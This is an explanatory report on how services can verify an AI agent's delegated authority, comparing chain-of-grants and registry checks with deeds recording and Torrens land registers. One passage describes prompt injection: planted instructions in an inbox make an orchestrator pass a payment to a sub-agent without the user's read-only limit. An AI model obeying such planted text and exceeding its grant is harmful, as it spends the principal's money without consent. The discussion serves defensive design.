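# Verifying an AI Agent's Delegated Authority: Following the Chain of Grants or Consulting a Registry, with Lessons from Land Title

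## What has to be proved, and two ways of proving it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as querying databases, sending messages, placing orders and paying bills. Increasingly, one agent plans a task and hands parts of it to others. These agents have no rights of their own, and may use a person's money or data only because that person or an organisation gave permission. This permission, called delegated authority, may pass through several agents before one of them sends a request to a service. The service needs a way to check that authority before it decides whether to act.

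Buyers of land have a similar problem, since a seller's word is poor evidence of ownership. Legal systems provide two main ways to check it. A buyer can trace ownership through old deeds or rely on an official register of owners. Both methods have counterparts in the systems engineers now propose for agents.

### An invented purchase

Suppose Ana manages a laboratory, and her employer lets her spend up to $10,000. She lets a planning agent buy laboratory supplies. The planning agent passes part of the job to a purchasing agent, which passes a smaller part to a payment agent.

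| Permission from | To | Up to | Suppliers | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Planning agent | $5,000 | Any seller of laboratory supplies | 18:00 |
| Planning agent | Purchasing agent | $1,200 | Two named suppliers | 15:00 |
| Purchasing agent | Payment agent | $400 | One named supplier | 13:00 |

At 12:40 the supplier's bank receives a request from the payment agent to pay the supplier $380.

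A principal is any person, organisation or agent that can hold authority, so Ana, her employer and all three agents are principals. Each row of the table records a grant, an act by which one principal permits another to do something within stated limits. Ana's is the root grant, which is the first in the sequence and is made by a human entitled to make it. The three grants form a delegation chain, and each is a link. The limits shrink from row to row because a grantor may pass on no more authority than it holds, a rule called narrowing here and "attenuation" in most security papers. The bank, which has to decide whether to act, is the verifier.

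The request looks fine because the amount is under $400, the supplier is right, and there are twenty minutes to spare. But it could look the same if Ana had withdrawn the planning agent's permission at noon, if the purchasing agent had never received its $1,200, or if Ana had no power to spend her employer's money.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and who said so

Authentication establishes who is asking. The bank has to confirm that the request came from the payment agent and not from some other program that has learned the supplier's name and the amount. People undermine this step when they give an agent their own password. In its post *Back to the Future*, NIST, the US standards agency, says this is common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. A bank that receives Ana's password treats the agent as Ana, with her whole $10,000, and logs her as the payer. NIST would rather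 give each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to its operator's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one digital permission for another, makes the same distinction. It calls the arrangement impersonation when the service cannot tell the agent from the person, and delegation when the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts for someone else.

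Authorization determines what the asker may do. A working connection to the bank's payment service does not prove that an agent may make payments, since an agent can often reach tools it has no permission to use. One permission also does not imply another. Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone. Similarly, the purchasing agent might be allowed to read every invoice in the laboratory but not to pay any of them.

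The remaining question is where the permission came from. Security writers usually, and reasonably, treat this as part of authorization. This report treats it separately because the bank could identify the payment agent correctly, read its $400 limit correctly, and still pay out money that nobody entitled to spend it had agreed to spend. The agents can't supply that agreement themselves. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that no automated system generates its own authority, and that the legitimacy of a delegated action depends on the integrity of the chain behind it.

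In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) make this point about payments, writing that an agent is "a subject of authority, not a source of it". A genuine request can still be unauthorized, they argue, if the agent has strayed outside its purpose, its sponsor's authority has changed since the grant, or the details differ from those a human approved. They work for ChainIT, which sells a product to address this problem, but their argument doesn't depend on the product. They also concede that the problem existed before AI agents, since a finance director can keep using a delegation after the company has amended it.

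### Where Ana, the agents and the bank stand

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, sort the principals in such a case into five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human whose request starts the work. That is Ana.
- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agents, sets policy and issues their credentials. Here it is Ana's employer.
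- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the agent that interprets the task and breaks it up. The planning agent does this.
- Layer 3 holds the sub-agents, which are the purchasing agent and the payment agent.
- Layer 4 is the tool that carries out the final operation, in this case the bank's payment service.

The numbers give the order in which authority passes down, but a chain need not have exactly five stops. Ana's has two agents in Layer 3, and Surapani and colleagues allow for chains that branch and merge. Operators complicate things further, because a user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids. The model also doesn't quite fit Ana's case, because it treats the human as the source of legitimate authority. That suits a consumer spending her own money, but Ana is spending her employer's. Her right to make the root grant came from an organisation, and a careful bank would want to know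 about that too.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that meet all three requirements reliably from end to end.

Agents in the middle layers are prone to an old failure that security engineers call the confused deputy. Hardy gave it that name in *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler drew authority from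 two sources and could not keep them apart. Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure among AI agents. A user lets an orchestrator summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted instructions to make a payment. The orchestrator hands these to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. A verifier that traced the permission back to the user, limits included, would have refused, because the user had allowed only reading. The same check would not help if planted text steered Ana's payment agent into placing an unneeded $380 order with the permitted supplier before 13:00.

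Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that even if planted text could not trick agents, a system would still have to settle whether agent B, when agent A hands it work, acts with A's authority, its own, or neither. Under narrowing, the payment agent may spend the $400 that the purchasing agent passed to it, but not the purchasing agent's remaining $800. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that a system must check both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits for every action, at the time of the request.

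### Signatures, tokens and issuing servers

All of this needs evidence that a machine can check, and the basic tool is the digital signature. A signer has two matching keys and keeps one secret while publishing the other. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The bank needs separate evidence of whose key it is. Without that, a valid signature would show only that somebody approved $400.

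A signature also does not show that what someone signed was wise. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that signing cannot establish that an agent's output was benign, though it gives investigators tamper-evident proof of what the agent sent and of the delegation path behind it.

A token is a signed digital message stating who may do what, for whom and until when. The payment agent's token might contain the agent's name, Ana's name, the supplier, the $400 limit and the 13:00 deadline. In many systems, agents get tokens from an issuing server rather than writing their own. The server checks the token an agent presents and returns a new one, often with tighter limits. The purchasing agent would present its $1,200 token and ask for a $400 one for the payment agent to use.

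Tokens do not automatically do everything a stranger might expect of them. Many are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can spend with it. NIST recommends methods that also make the presenter prove possession of a key. The exchange standard does not tightly link the new token to the old one, either. If Ana's employer cancels the old token, whether the new one stops working too depends on how the particular system was set up, according to Jones and colleagues. A token in this standard can list everyone who has passed the permission along, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) warns that recording the chain does not narrow the permission. A token could name Ana and all three agents in the right order and still authorize spending the original $5,000.

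### Inspecting the history or asking for the present position

The bank can trace the permission in two ways.

One way is to inspect the history of grants. The payment agent presents all three, and the bank checks that each signature is genuine, that no grant exceeds the one before it, that none has expired, and that the first came from someone entitled to make it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls for this kind of check when agents delegate to other agents. It says the last service must be able to verify the entire path back to the original user, not just the sub-agent making the request. If the bank already has the keys it needs, it may be able to do this without contacting anyone. The weakness is that a grant is evidence only of what the grantor did at the time. If Ana signs at 11:00 and changes her mind at noon, the 11:00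 signature is still valid.

The other way is to consult a registry, a trusted and maintained record of who holds what authority now. The bank checks the registry to find out whether the payment agent may spend $380 with this supplier, and does not need to see the grants themselves. Blackburn and colleagues propose something close to this. In their design, an unalterable entry documents each grant, but the verifier looks up the grant's current status when it is about to rely on it.

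A shared record can also hold facts that no single chain contains. Suppose the purchasing agent, whose own limit is $1,200, authorizes four payment agents to spend $400 each. Each grant is below the limit and every chain passes inspection, but together the grants allow $1,600, so somebody has to keep a running total.

In exchange, the bank must trust whoever keeps the record, be able to reach the record, and hope it is up to date. There is always some delay, called the stale period, between a change in someone's authority and the verifier learning of it, and the bank may approve an unauthorized payment during that time.

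Working systems combine the two methods. Blackburn and colleagues keep both the history of grants and their current status. South describes a similar choice when one agent passes a narrower permission to another. If a central server narrows the permission, withdrawing it is simpler but each step takes longer. If the token itself carries the limits, agents can delegate without calling the server, but South calls withdrawal in that case a largely unsolved problem.

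Land law has roughly the same two ways of proving ownership. In some places the state keeps an archive of deeds, and a buyer's lawyer traces ownership back through them. In others it keeps a register, and the entry itself establishes who owns the land. The parallel is an inference, since the security papers named above argue from computer access control, not property law, and it has one large defect.

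Someone who sells land gives up the plot for money and can't take it back the next week. When Ana authorizes the planning agent, by contrast, she can still spend $10,000 herself. The agent gets a narrower copy of her authority, which she can usually revoke.

Barka and Sandhu's *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* provides terms for this difference, based on how people delegate roles in computer systems. In a "monotonic" delegation, the delegator keeps the power he or she delegates. A professor who asks a secretary to do a task in the professor's name remains a full member of the committee and can end the arrangement at will. At the other extreme, a professor who permanently gives up the committee seat to a colleague loses every permission that went with it, and only the security officer can restore them. This second arrangement is close to a sale. Ana's delegation is temporary, partial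 and monotonic, and it runs through several steps. Unfortunately, Barka and Sandhu left multi-step delegation, the kind that agents involve, out of their final model as too complicated.

A delegator keeps the authority they delegate, so several parties can hold it at once. At 12:40, four hold authority to buy Ana's laboratory supplies, all drawing on the same budget. A plot of land normally has one owner at a time, even if that owner is a married couple or a company. The earlier grants in a delegation chain must also still be in force. A completed sale of land ordinarily stays good whatever the seller does afterwards, so a buyer studying old deeds is studying finished events. Barka and Sandhu give the example of Alice, who delegates a role to Bob, who delegates it to Charlie. If Alice revokes Bob's membership, Charlie loses his as well.

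A lease with a sublease would be a closer match to delegation than a sale. The landlord remains the owner, the tenant can pass on only what the lease allows, and the subtenant may lose the right to stay once the lease ends. Ana might withdraw the planning agent's permission at 12:30, which would be like ending the lease. The payment agent's authority over the $400 should then end too, although its token will look as valid to the bank at 12:40 as it did at noon.

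## Proving land title from a history of deeds

Most land titles in the United States rest on deeds recording, a system in which a public archive stores land documents but does not decide who owns the land. *Torrens and Recording* (McCormack, 1992), a law review article comparing archives with registers, traces the first such archive to the Massachusetts Bay Colony in the 1600s. Today a county office usually keeps the archive. When a buyer or lender brings in a deed or mortgage, a clerk stamps it with the time, files a copy and enters it in an index. Nobody at the office decides whether the document is legally effective, so each new buyer has to, usually through a lawyer or a title company.

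### Backwards, then forwards

The searcher works mainly from two alphabetical indexes. The grantee index lists documents under the name of whoever received the land, and the grantor index lists them under the name of whoever transferred it.

LawShelf's *The Recording Acts*, a teaching text, gives the example of a buyer purchasing land from John Smith. The buyer looks up Smith in the grantee index and finds that Mary White deeded him the property on April 17, 1973. The buyer then looks up White in the same index to see who deeded it to her, and so on. This search traces the chain of title, the sequence of documents by which ownership passed to the present owner. The search ends at an accepted starting document, which may be the government's original grant of the land, known as a patent, or in many states a deed old enough that the law lets searchers ignore most of what came before.

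An unbroken chain shows only that each owner once received the land. Any of them might also have sold it to somebody else, mortgaged it, or let a neighbour run a pipe across it. So the searcher works forwards through the grantor index, checking what each owner granted while holding the land. A mortgage from 1980 is harmless if the lender later recorded a release.

Tracing title through name indexes is slow. When an owner's name is missing from the grantee index, perhaps because she inherited, McCormack says the searcher may have to guess how she got the land. A tract index, which groups documents by parcel, is much easier to use, but clerks must work out which parcel each document affects. Few states kept official tract indexes when McCormack wrote, though title companies often build their own.

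The searcher then has to read the documents and check that the giver in each deed was the receiver in the one before. Small errors in names matter. Open Casebook's *Recording Acts* reprints a 1988 Ohio case in which a creditor had a $3,331.76 judgment against Michael Bolan, but the docket book listed him as "Bolen". Bolan's land changed hands twice before the creditor tried to collect from it. The appeals court refused to apply an old rule that a similar-sounding spelling is good enough.

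The description of the land needs the same care. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *MidCountry Bank v. Krueger* (2010), a couple mortgaged three parcels to a bank and handed in the mortgage with a deed covering only two of them. The county office copied the deed's description into the index entry for the mortgage, so the third parcel appeared to be free of debt. A professional searcher examined that parcel twice before Cherolyn Hinshaw bought it and did not find the mortgage. After the lawsuit began, she searched again, as did a searcher for the bank, and neither found it, although the parcel was listed on page three of the scanned mortgage. The court held that the mortgage still bound Hinshaw because it was in the grantor-grantee index under the sellers' names. Under this rule, called constructive notice, the law treats buyers as knowing what is in the record, whether or not they looked.

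A deed's date should fall within the time when the signer owned the land. Most states require the signer to acknowledge the signature before a notary. A searcher still can't tell from a copy whether the signer was really the owner, was of sound mind, or had been tricked. *Off-Record Risks*, a law review article, notes that finding incapacity or fraud might take an investigation into past owners' personal circumstances. Ordinary searches don't include such an investigation.

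### A deed the search cannot find

Suppose that in June 2026 Ellis wants to buy a vacant lot from Brandt. Four people have owned it since a developer sold it in 1979.

| Deed | Signed | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to Abbott | 1979 | 1979 |
| Abbott to Brandt | 1994 | 1994 |
| Brandt to Castillo | 2011 | Never |
| Castillo to Dunn | 2016 | 2016 |

Dunn owns the lot. Brandt sold it fifteen years ago, has noticed that nobody recorded the sale, and is selling it again.

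Ellis looks up Brandt in the grantee index and finds a deed from Abbott, then looks up Abbott and finds a deed from the developer, which can serve as the starting document. Working forwards, Ellis finds that Abbott transferred the lot to Brandt in 1994 and that Brandt has not transferred it since, so Brandt's title looks sound. Dunn's deed is in the archive, but the index lists it under Castillo and Dunn, and Ellis has no reason to look up either name.

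Dunn has a wild deed. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild Deeds* (2019), defines this as a recorded deed that does not appear in the chain of title because someone failed to record or properly index an earlier deed. The dictionary also uses the term for a deed from someone who never owned the land. *Recorder's Office*, a chapter in a practice manual, warns that the standard search will not disclose deeds outside the chain.

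If Ellis pays, knows nothing of the earlier sales, and records his deed before anyone records the 2011 deed, Ellis will probably get the lot. The classic case is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Hughes* (1912). In May 1906 Carrie Hoerger sold a vacant Minneapolis lot to L. A. Hughes for $25 and mailed him a deed with the buyer's name left blank. In April 1909 she sold the same lot to two dealers, Duryea & Wilson, for another $25. They sold it that November to the city's Board of Education, which recorded its deed on January 27, 1910. Hughes filled in his name and recorded his deed on December 16, 1910. Duryea & Wilson recorded their deed from Hoerger five days later.

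The Board lost even though it had recorded its deed almost eleven months before Hughes recorded his. When Hughes recorded, the archive contained a deed from Duryea & Wilson but nothing showing that they had ever owned the lot. The court held that a deed from an apparent stranger did not give him notice. Hughes counted as the later buyer because his deed took effect only when he filled in the blank.

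The Board could have discovered the problem by looking up Duryea & Wilson in the grantee index, where it would have found nothing. Similarly, a buyer dealing with Dunn could trace the title back only as far as Castillo. A search back from the latest owner reveals this kind of gap, but a search forward from the original owner doesn't.

This asymmetry seems to carry over to agents, though this is an inference. Like Dunn's buyer, a bank that receives a delegation chain with a missing grant can see the gap. But the chain supplies only the backward half of a title search, and the bank has no grantor index to check for a withdrawal by Ana.

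A title search can also miss a deed that was recorded too early. In the Alaska Supreme Court's *Sabo v. Horvath* (1976), Grover Lowery was living on federal land that he had applied to buy. He sold it to the Horvaths in January 1970, and they recorded their deed two days later. The government did not issue his patent until August 1973. That October he sold the same five acres to the Sabos, who recorded in December. The court admitted that the equities were closely balanced but gave the land to the Sabos, because a searcher who checked Lowery's dealings from the date of his patent would have missed the Horvaths' deed. It reasoned that buyers might otherwise have to check every past owner back to the owner's birth or the start of the records, and that it was less trouble for the Horvaths to record a second time.

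Reppy (2010), in *Some Issues Raised by Alaska's Recording Act*, questions that result and asks whether digitized records will lead the court to require wider searches. The idea has some merit, because a computer can search a name without a start date with almost no extra effort. The Minnesota mortgage is a reason for caution, because every searcher missed it even though the county's records were already on a computer.

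### What the stamp proves

Recording proves that a document exists and that it reached the office by a certain time. McCormack describes the government as merely a depository of copies, which usually accepts a document without judging whether it is legally effective. Recording a void deed does not normally make it valid. Recording may create a presumption that a deed is valid, but an opponent can usually rebut it.

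Under an old principle, nobody can give what they do not have. Open Casebook illustrates it with George C. Parker, a New York con artist who specialized in selling the Brooklyn Bridge. His buyers got nothing, however elaborate their paperwork. Recording their deeds at the county office would not have helped them. The office can file a forged deed with the same stamp as a genuine one.

A deed can also be valid without being in the archive. Castillo owned the lot for five years under an unrecorded deed. A person can gain some rights without any document by occupying land for long enough, and some short leases and builders' claims for unpaid work can bind a buyer without appearing in the records. Careful buyers therefore visit the property. The law generally treats buyers as knowing whatever an inspection would have revealed, so if Dunn had been living in a house on the lot, Ellis would probably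 lose. In an essay excerpted in Open Casebook, the property scholar Carol Rose describes a buyer who lost because he hadn't asked why someone was shovelling manure onto the land.

### Two buyers, three rules

Without a recording law, if an owner sold the same land twice, the first buyer would generally keep the land, because the seller had nothing left to sell to the second. Every state has changed this rule by statute, in one of three ways.

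Suppose Olsen sells a field to Price on March 1 and sells it again to Quinn on March 10. Price records on March 12 and Quinn on March 15. Both pay in full, and on March 10 Quinn has no way of knowing about the sale to Price. In the last column, Quinn instead knows about the first sale and records on March 11.

| Rule | What the second buyer needs | Owner on these dates | Owner if Quinn knew and recorded first |
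|---|---|---|---|
| Race | To record first | Price | Quinn |
| Notice | To have bought without notice of the first sale | Quinn | Price |
| Race-notice | Both | Price | Price |

Under a notice rule Quinn owns the field from March 10, even though Price recorded first. Under a race-notice rule Quinn loses despite buying in good faith, because Price recorded three days earlier. Minnesota and Alaska have race-notice statutes. Minnesota's makes an unrecorded deed void against a later good-faith buyer who pays and "whose conveyance is first duly recorded". Only Delaware, Louisiana and North Carolina keep a race rule for deeds, and most other states use race-notice.

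A race rule is attractive because a buyer can rely on the record alone. Rose writes that colonial recording laws, starting with Massachusetts in 1640, read like race statutes, but that courts and legislatures found the results unacceptable. They sympathized with people who forgot to record or whose papers a clerk had mislaid, and they were especially unwilling to reward a second buyer who knew about the first. So they began to take notice into account, and buyers again had to worry about facts outside the record.

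Agents mostly don't need a rule like this, since two of them can hold the same authority at once.

### How far back to look

A searcher could in principle trace every title back to the original government grant. Baker, Miceli and colleagues (2002) used an economic model in *Optimal Title Search* to study how far back a buyer should go. In a sequential search, the buyer decides at each step whether another step is worth its cost. Older records cost more to search because they deteriorate. In an invented example, searching another twenty years of records costs $300 and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a claim that would cost the buyer $400,000. The extra search is worth only $200 on average, so the buyer should stop.

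Baker and colleagues found that searching the whole record is generally not optimal. A sensible search therefore does not establish title with certainty. They tested their model on the search limits in state statutes and guidelines, which varied between states as the model predicted.

Many of these limits come from marketable title acts, which McCormack lists among the main reforms that states have adopted. Such an act defines a "root of title", typically the latest deed recorded at least a set number of years ago, and extinguishes most older claims unless someone has re-recorded them. *Search Requirements*, a title insurer's guide from Virtual Underwriter, gives the period as forty years in Connecticut. Goodman (2026), in *How Far Back Does A Title Search Go*, gives the same period for Minnesota but adds that some searches go back more than a century. Under a forty-year act, Ellis needs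 a deed recorded by June 1986, and Abbott's from 1979 is the latest that qualifies. Most disputes over who owned the developer's land before that deed no longer matter.

These acts can also validate defective deeds. In a 2013 Wyoming Supreme Court case, a power company's right to run a pole line across the Esterholdts' land came from a wild deed, and the Esterholdts asked the courts to declare the right invalid. The trial court held that the state's marketable title act had validated it, and the Supreme Court affirmed. The Board of Education's deed had failed against Hughes because nothing connected it to an owner. The Wyoming deed had the same defect but was old enough to be an acceptable starting point under the act.

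This seems to have little use in delegation. Ana's chain is a few hours old, and a bank that started from the second grant would skip the only grant a human made.

### Paying for what the search misses

Even a good search leaves some risk, so buyers and lenders take out title insurance. The policyholder pays once, and the insurer covers losses and legal costs from defects that already existed when it issued the policy. The policy does not determine who owns the land. If Ellis bought the lot and then lost it to Dunn, Ellis could claim the loss from the insurer, but Dunn would keep the lot.

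Title insurers work mostly to avoid claims. An insurer that searched Dunn's title would see the gap at Castillo and probably want the missing deed recorded before issuing a policy. In a survey by the American Land Title Association, the insurers' trade body, the work from search to final policy averaged 22 hours a file in 2023, and about 45 hours for difficult files (*Title Insurance Curative Work Study Report*, 2024). Those hours include closing the sale and handling the money as well as searching the title.

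Title insurers wrote $18.6 billion in premiums on 13.6 million policies in 2025, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. Their losses and claim expenses came to $807.7 million, or 4.4% of net premiums earned. ALTA (2026) gives premiums of $18.5 billion and claims paid of just over $667 million. ALTA's claims figure covers money paid during the year, while NAIC's also reflects reserves for unsettled claims.

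The best figures on fraud and forgery come from Milliman, an actuarial firm working for ALTA. Its *Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance Industry* (2024) covers residential policies from 2013 to 2022 and attributes 21% of insurers' spending on claims to fraud and forgery. These claims averaged $143,518 each, against $26,328 for all others. A follow-up, *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025), covers the ten years to 2023 and puts the share at 19.6% for purchases and 40.3% for refinancings, in which an owner replaces one mortgage with another. Insurers supplied the data, Milliman did not audit it, and ALTA, as the industry's trade body, has an interest in showing that the dangers are real.

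Together, these figures suggest that only about one cent of each premium dollar goes to fraud and forgery claims. The estimate is rough because the years and policies don't match exactly. Milliman also found that 29% of claim costs in the earlier period came from problems that no search of public records could reveal, including mistakes in closing the sale. Much of the rest came from more ordinary problems, such as unpaid mortgages and liens, and mistakes by the searchers.

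Whether buyers get good value is disputed. Milliman attributes the low payouts to insurers spending the premiums on finding and fixing defects beforehand. *Title Insurance* (2022), a law review article, accepts that insurers mainly eliminate risk, but argues that the price still exceeds the full cost of the product, including searches. It blames this partly on industry concentration but mostly on customers who give little attention to price. The regulators' accounts don't settle the dispute. They show that money title agents received or kept made up 72.6% of the industry's operating expenses in 2025, but not how much of that money paid for searches.

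## Proving land title from a register

Many countries spare buyers most of this work through title registration, in which the register entry itself establishes who owns the land. Someone buying a lot from Brandt checks that Brandt's name is on the entry and doesn't need to know how Brandt got the land. The best-known form is the Torrens system, named after Robert Richard Torrens, who introduced it in South Australia in 1858.

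The colony of South Australia had inherited the English practice of proving ownership with an unbroken series of deeds, but it worked badly there, according to the Government of South Australia's *History of the Torrens system*. Early deeds were often little more than receipts, and didn't show the land's size or location. Those details were on district maps, which were often wrong. Owners had lost many of the original deeds, absentees held others, and sellers often refused to hand over theirs. A buyer could lose everything if an unexpected deed turned up later.

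Torrens had spent 13 years as Collector of Customs in Adelaide, where a ship's owner proved ownership with a certificate on which officials registered every dealing with the ship. He thought land could work the same way. He entered the colony's parliament in 1857 and introduced a bill under which a seller would surrender the old title, the government would issue a new one, and registration alone would make a dealing valid. The rest of Australia soon copied the system.

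England and Wales designed their own register, which works on the same basic principle. It holds more than 27 million titles and covers over 90% of the land, according to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

### From the first entry to the next sale

Before a registry can register land, it has to work out who owns the land. An applicant for first registration sends in the old deeds, and the registry examines them much as Ellis's lawyer would. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 12* warns that nobody can be sure the registry will grant a title until it has finished this examination. Anyone buying from the applicant in the meantime has to read the old deeds too.

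Once the registry is satisfied with the evidence of title, it gives the land a title number and makes an entry showing the owner and any mortgages and other rights it knows about. Later buyers start from that entry, so in effect the state does one title search for all of them. A marketable title act also lets buyers ignore old history, but because time has passed rather than because an official has examined the evidence. In England and Wales, most of this examination is finished. In 2025-26 HM Land Registry received 67,490 applications for first registration, compared with 4.2 million to update existing titles.

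When the land is later sold, the buyer pays and the seller signs a transfer, which gives the registry a reason to change the entry. Legal ownership passes only when the registry makes that change.

Suppose Brandt's lot had been on a register since 1979, and Castillo bought it in 2011 but never applied for registration. When Dunn came to buy from Castillo in 2016, the register would still have listed Brandt as the owner. If Dunn had paid anyway, the registry would have refused to register the transfer because it didn't come from the registered owner, whereas the county office accepted Dunn's deed.

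The buyer's search is therefore short. The buyer gets a dated official copy of the entry. Shortly before paying, the buyer asks for an official search, which reports any adverse changes since that date and any applications the registry has received but not yet dealt with. More than 90% of requests for copies and searches are automated and answered instantly.

### Mirror, curtain and insurance

Lawyers usually explain title registration through three principles, each of which has exceptions.

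Every land registration system lets some unregistered rights bind a buyer, although under the mirror principle the register should accurately and completely reflect the current rights in a piece of land. The Australian state of Victoria calls these unregistered rights paramount interests, and they include the rights of a tenant in possession, public rights of way and unpaid land tax. In England and Wales, many short leases bind a buyer without appearing on the register, and so can the rights of people living on the land. A careful buyer therefore still has to visit the property. HM Land Registry also does not treat its title plans as conclusive about boundaries.

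The curtain principle lets a buyer ignore everything before the current entry. Buyers can safely do this because of indefeasibility, the rule that defects in earlier dealings cannot upset a registered owner's title. Suppose the developer who sold the lot in 1979 had never owned it. Under deeds recording, Brandt would normally have had nothing to sell. If the lot were registered land and Ellis bought it in good faith from the registered owner, the developer's lack of title would no longer matter.

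However, the curtain hides only the land's history. An old treatise on mortgage law, Chest of Books' *Sec 92 Registration of deeds and registration of titles*, explains that a buyer may rely on the register but must still check that the document the seller signs is valid. Even a correct entry naming Brandt as the lot's owner can't show that the person in the lawyer's office is Brandt. Victoria also makes an exception when two entries cover the same land. The person claiming under the earlier entry wins, so a buyer could lose because of history that the curtain was supposed to hide.

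Other exceptions to indefeasibility vary from place to place. A registered owner who obtained the title by fraud can lose it, and a court can hold an owner to a promise made to someone whose rights are unregistered. In Victoria, a person given land gets less protection than a buyer, while New South Wales treats the two alike. Legal systems also differ on whether registering a forged transfer gives an innocent buyer good title.

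Under the insurance principle, the state compensates people who lose out through errors in the register, though they do not necessarily have a right to the land. *The Future Registrar* (Watt, 2024), a presentation by a senior district registrar in Canada, calls the whole arrangement a Faustian bargain. Registration cures defects in title, and in exchange the government takes on risk that private individuals used to bear.

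Compensation isn't automatic. Under English law, claimants get nothing if they caused the loss through their own fraud or entirely through their own carelessness. In 2025-26 HM Land Registry settled 278 claims, with a recorded value of £1.6 million, without paying anything. It paid £2.4 million on another 775 claims whose maximum recorded value was £5.8 million.

### What the registrar checks

A registrar's mistake does more damage than a recording clerk's, because entering the wrong name may transfer land from one person to another, while filing a bad deed usually doesn't change who owns the land. So before acting on documents, registrars check that the application is complete, that the transfer comes from the registered owner, and that the owner signed it properly. In England and Wales, the registry typically sends out about 800,000 requests a year for information that applicants should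 have provided correctly in their original applications.

The registry depends on others for some of its checking. A spokesperson told Today's Conveyancer, in *‘Meaningful progress’ in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals*, that it relies on solicitors and other conveyancers, the professionals who handle property sales, to make the checks that prevent fraud. Since August 2025 it has also been ready to accept a kind of electronic signature whose provider first confirms the signer's identity, for example by facial recognition. Ana's bank had a valid signature but no evidence of whose key had made it, and this identity check supplies that evidence.

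Sometimes the person who signs isn't the owner. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, authorizes another, the attorney, to act for them. It is much closer to Ana's grant than a sale is, because the donor keeps the land, can limit what the attorney does, and can usually revoke the power. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 9* lists the checks that the registry makes on such a document:

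- The donor validly signed the power as a deed.
- The power was still in force on the date of the attorney's document.
- It authorized the attorney to do this particular thing.
- Where the law requires it, the donor made the power under the correct statute.

A bank would want to know roughly the same things, apart from the last, about each link in Ana's chain, although this comparison is an inference. The registry's checks are easier because its chains are short. For example, an attorney under a lasting power, the usual kind for people who may lose mental capacity, cannot appoint a replacement. If a power is more than 12 months old, the registry's rules allow it to ask for evidence that the donor had not revoked it, but it normally doesn't.

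HM Land Registry is much stricter about attorneys who give away the donor's property. If the donor still has mental capacity, *How to deal with property using a power of attorney* (2025) requires them to sign personally any transfer of land for nothing or below its market value. If the donor has lost capacity, the registry needs an order from the Court of Protection, which supervises decisions for people who lack capacity.

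Watt describes a British Columbia case, *Re Land Registry Act and Shaw* (1915), in which an attorney tried to use his power of attorney to assign the donor's mortgage to himself. The registrar refused to register the assignment. A lower court held that it was not the registrar's role to question whether the attorney's act was valid, but the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. Chief Justice MacDonald wrote that a registrar was not "a mere machine for making registration", even if a strictly literal reading of the statute would make him one.

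The ruling was narrower than that phrase suggests. MacDonald thought the lower court would have been right if the defect had not been apparent from the documents. The registrar could see, without investigating, that the same man was giving the mortgage away and receiving it.

Other cases that Watt collects set a similar limit on the registrar's role. In 1915 a divided Australian High Court upheld a registrar who refused to register a 500-year lease from a municipality, because municipalities had no power to grant such leases. In a 1921 case, Chief Justice Knox of the same court said that a registrar who knows a dealing is a breach of trust must refuse it, but that one who only suspects a breach has no right to start inquiries. A Saskatchewan judge had held in 1909 that registrars had no duty to inquire outside their own office. When a husband complained that a $1 transfer to his wife should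 not have taken effect until his death, Canada's Supreme Court held that the registrar was right not to correct the entry. Deciding between the couple would have required hearing evidence, which was a job for a court.

Watt warns that his cases are mostly old and Australian, and that many of the judges' remarks went beyond what they needed to decide. Still, the principle is sensible for any office that handles millions of documents. A registrar who followed it would catch an attorney who exceeded written limits, but would probably miss one who stayed within them while cheating the donor. The same would be true of an official who checked Ana's grants. If the purchasing agent had authority for $1,200 and passed on authority for $1,500, the two documents would show the error, but they would not show that someone had tricked Ana into signing.

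### Between the deal and the entry

If ownership passes only on registration, the seller still owns the land after the buyer has paid, until the transfer is registered. In that time, a dishonest seller could transfer the land to somebody else, and an honest seller's creditors could register claims against it.

England and Wales deal with this by letting the buyer reserve a place in the queue. When the buyer asks for an official search with priority, the registry notes the request on its day list, a running record of incoming applications. For the next 30 working days, the buyer's purchase takes priority over almost anything that reaches the register after the search. HM Land Registry's *Official Search of Whole (with priority)* gives the fee as £7 from December 2024. The registry illustrates the procedure with an example like this one:

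| Working day and time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:29 | The buyer's lawyer requests a search with priority | The buyer's protection begins |
| Day 6, 11:31 | Somebody else applies to register a gift of the same land | The registry puts the application on hold |
| Day 30, 11:59 | The buyer's lawyer applies to register the purchase | The purchase goes ahead of the gift |

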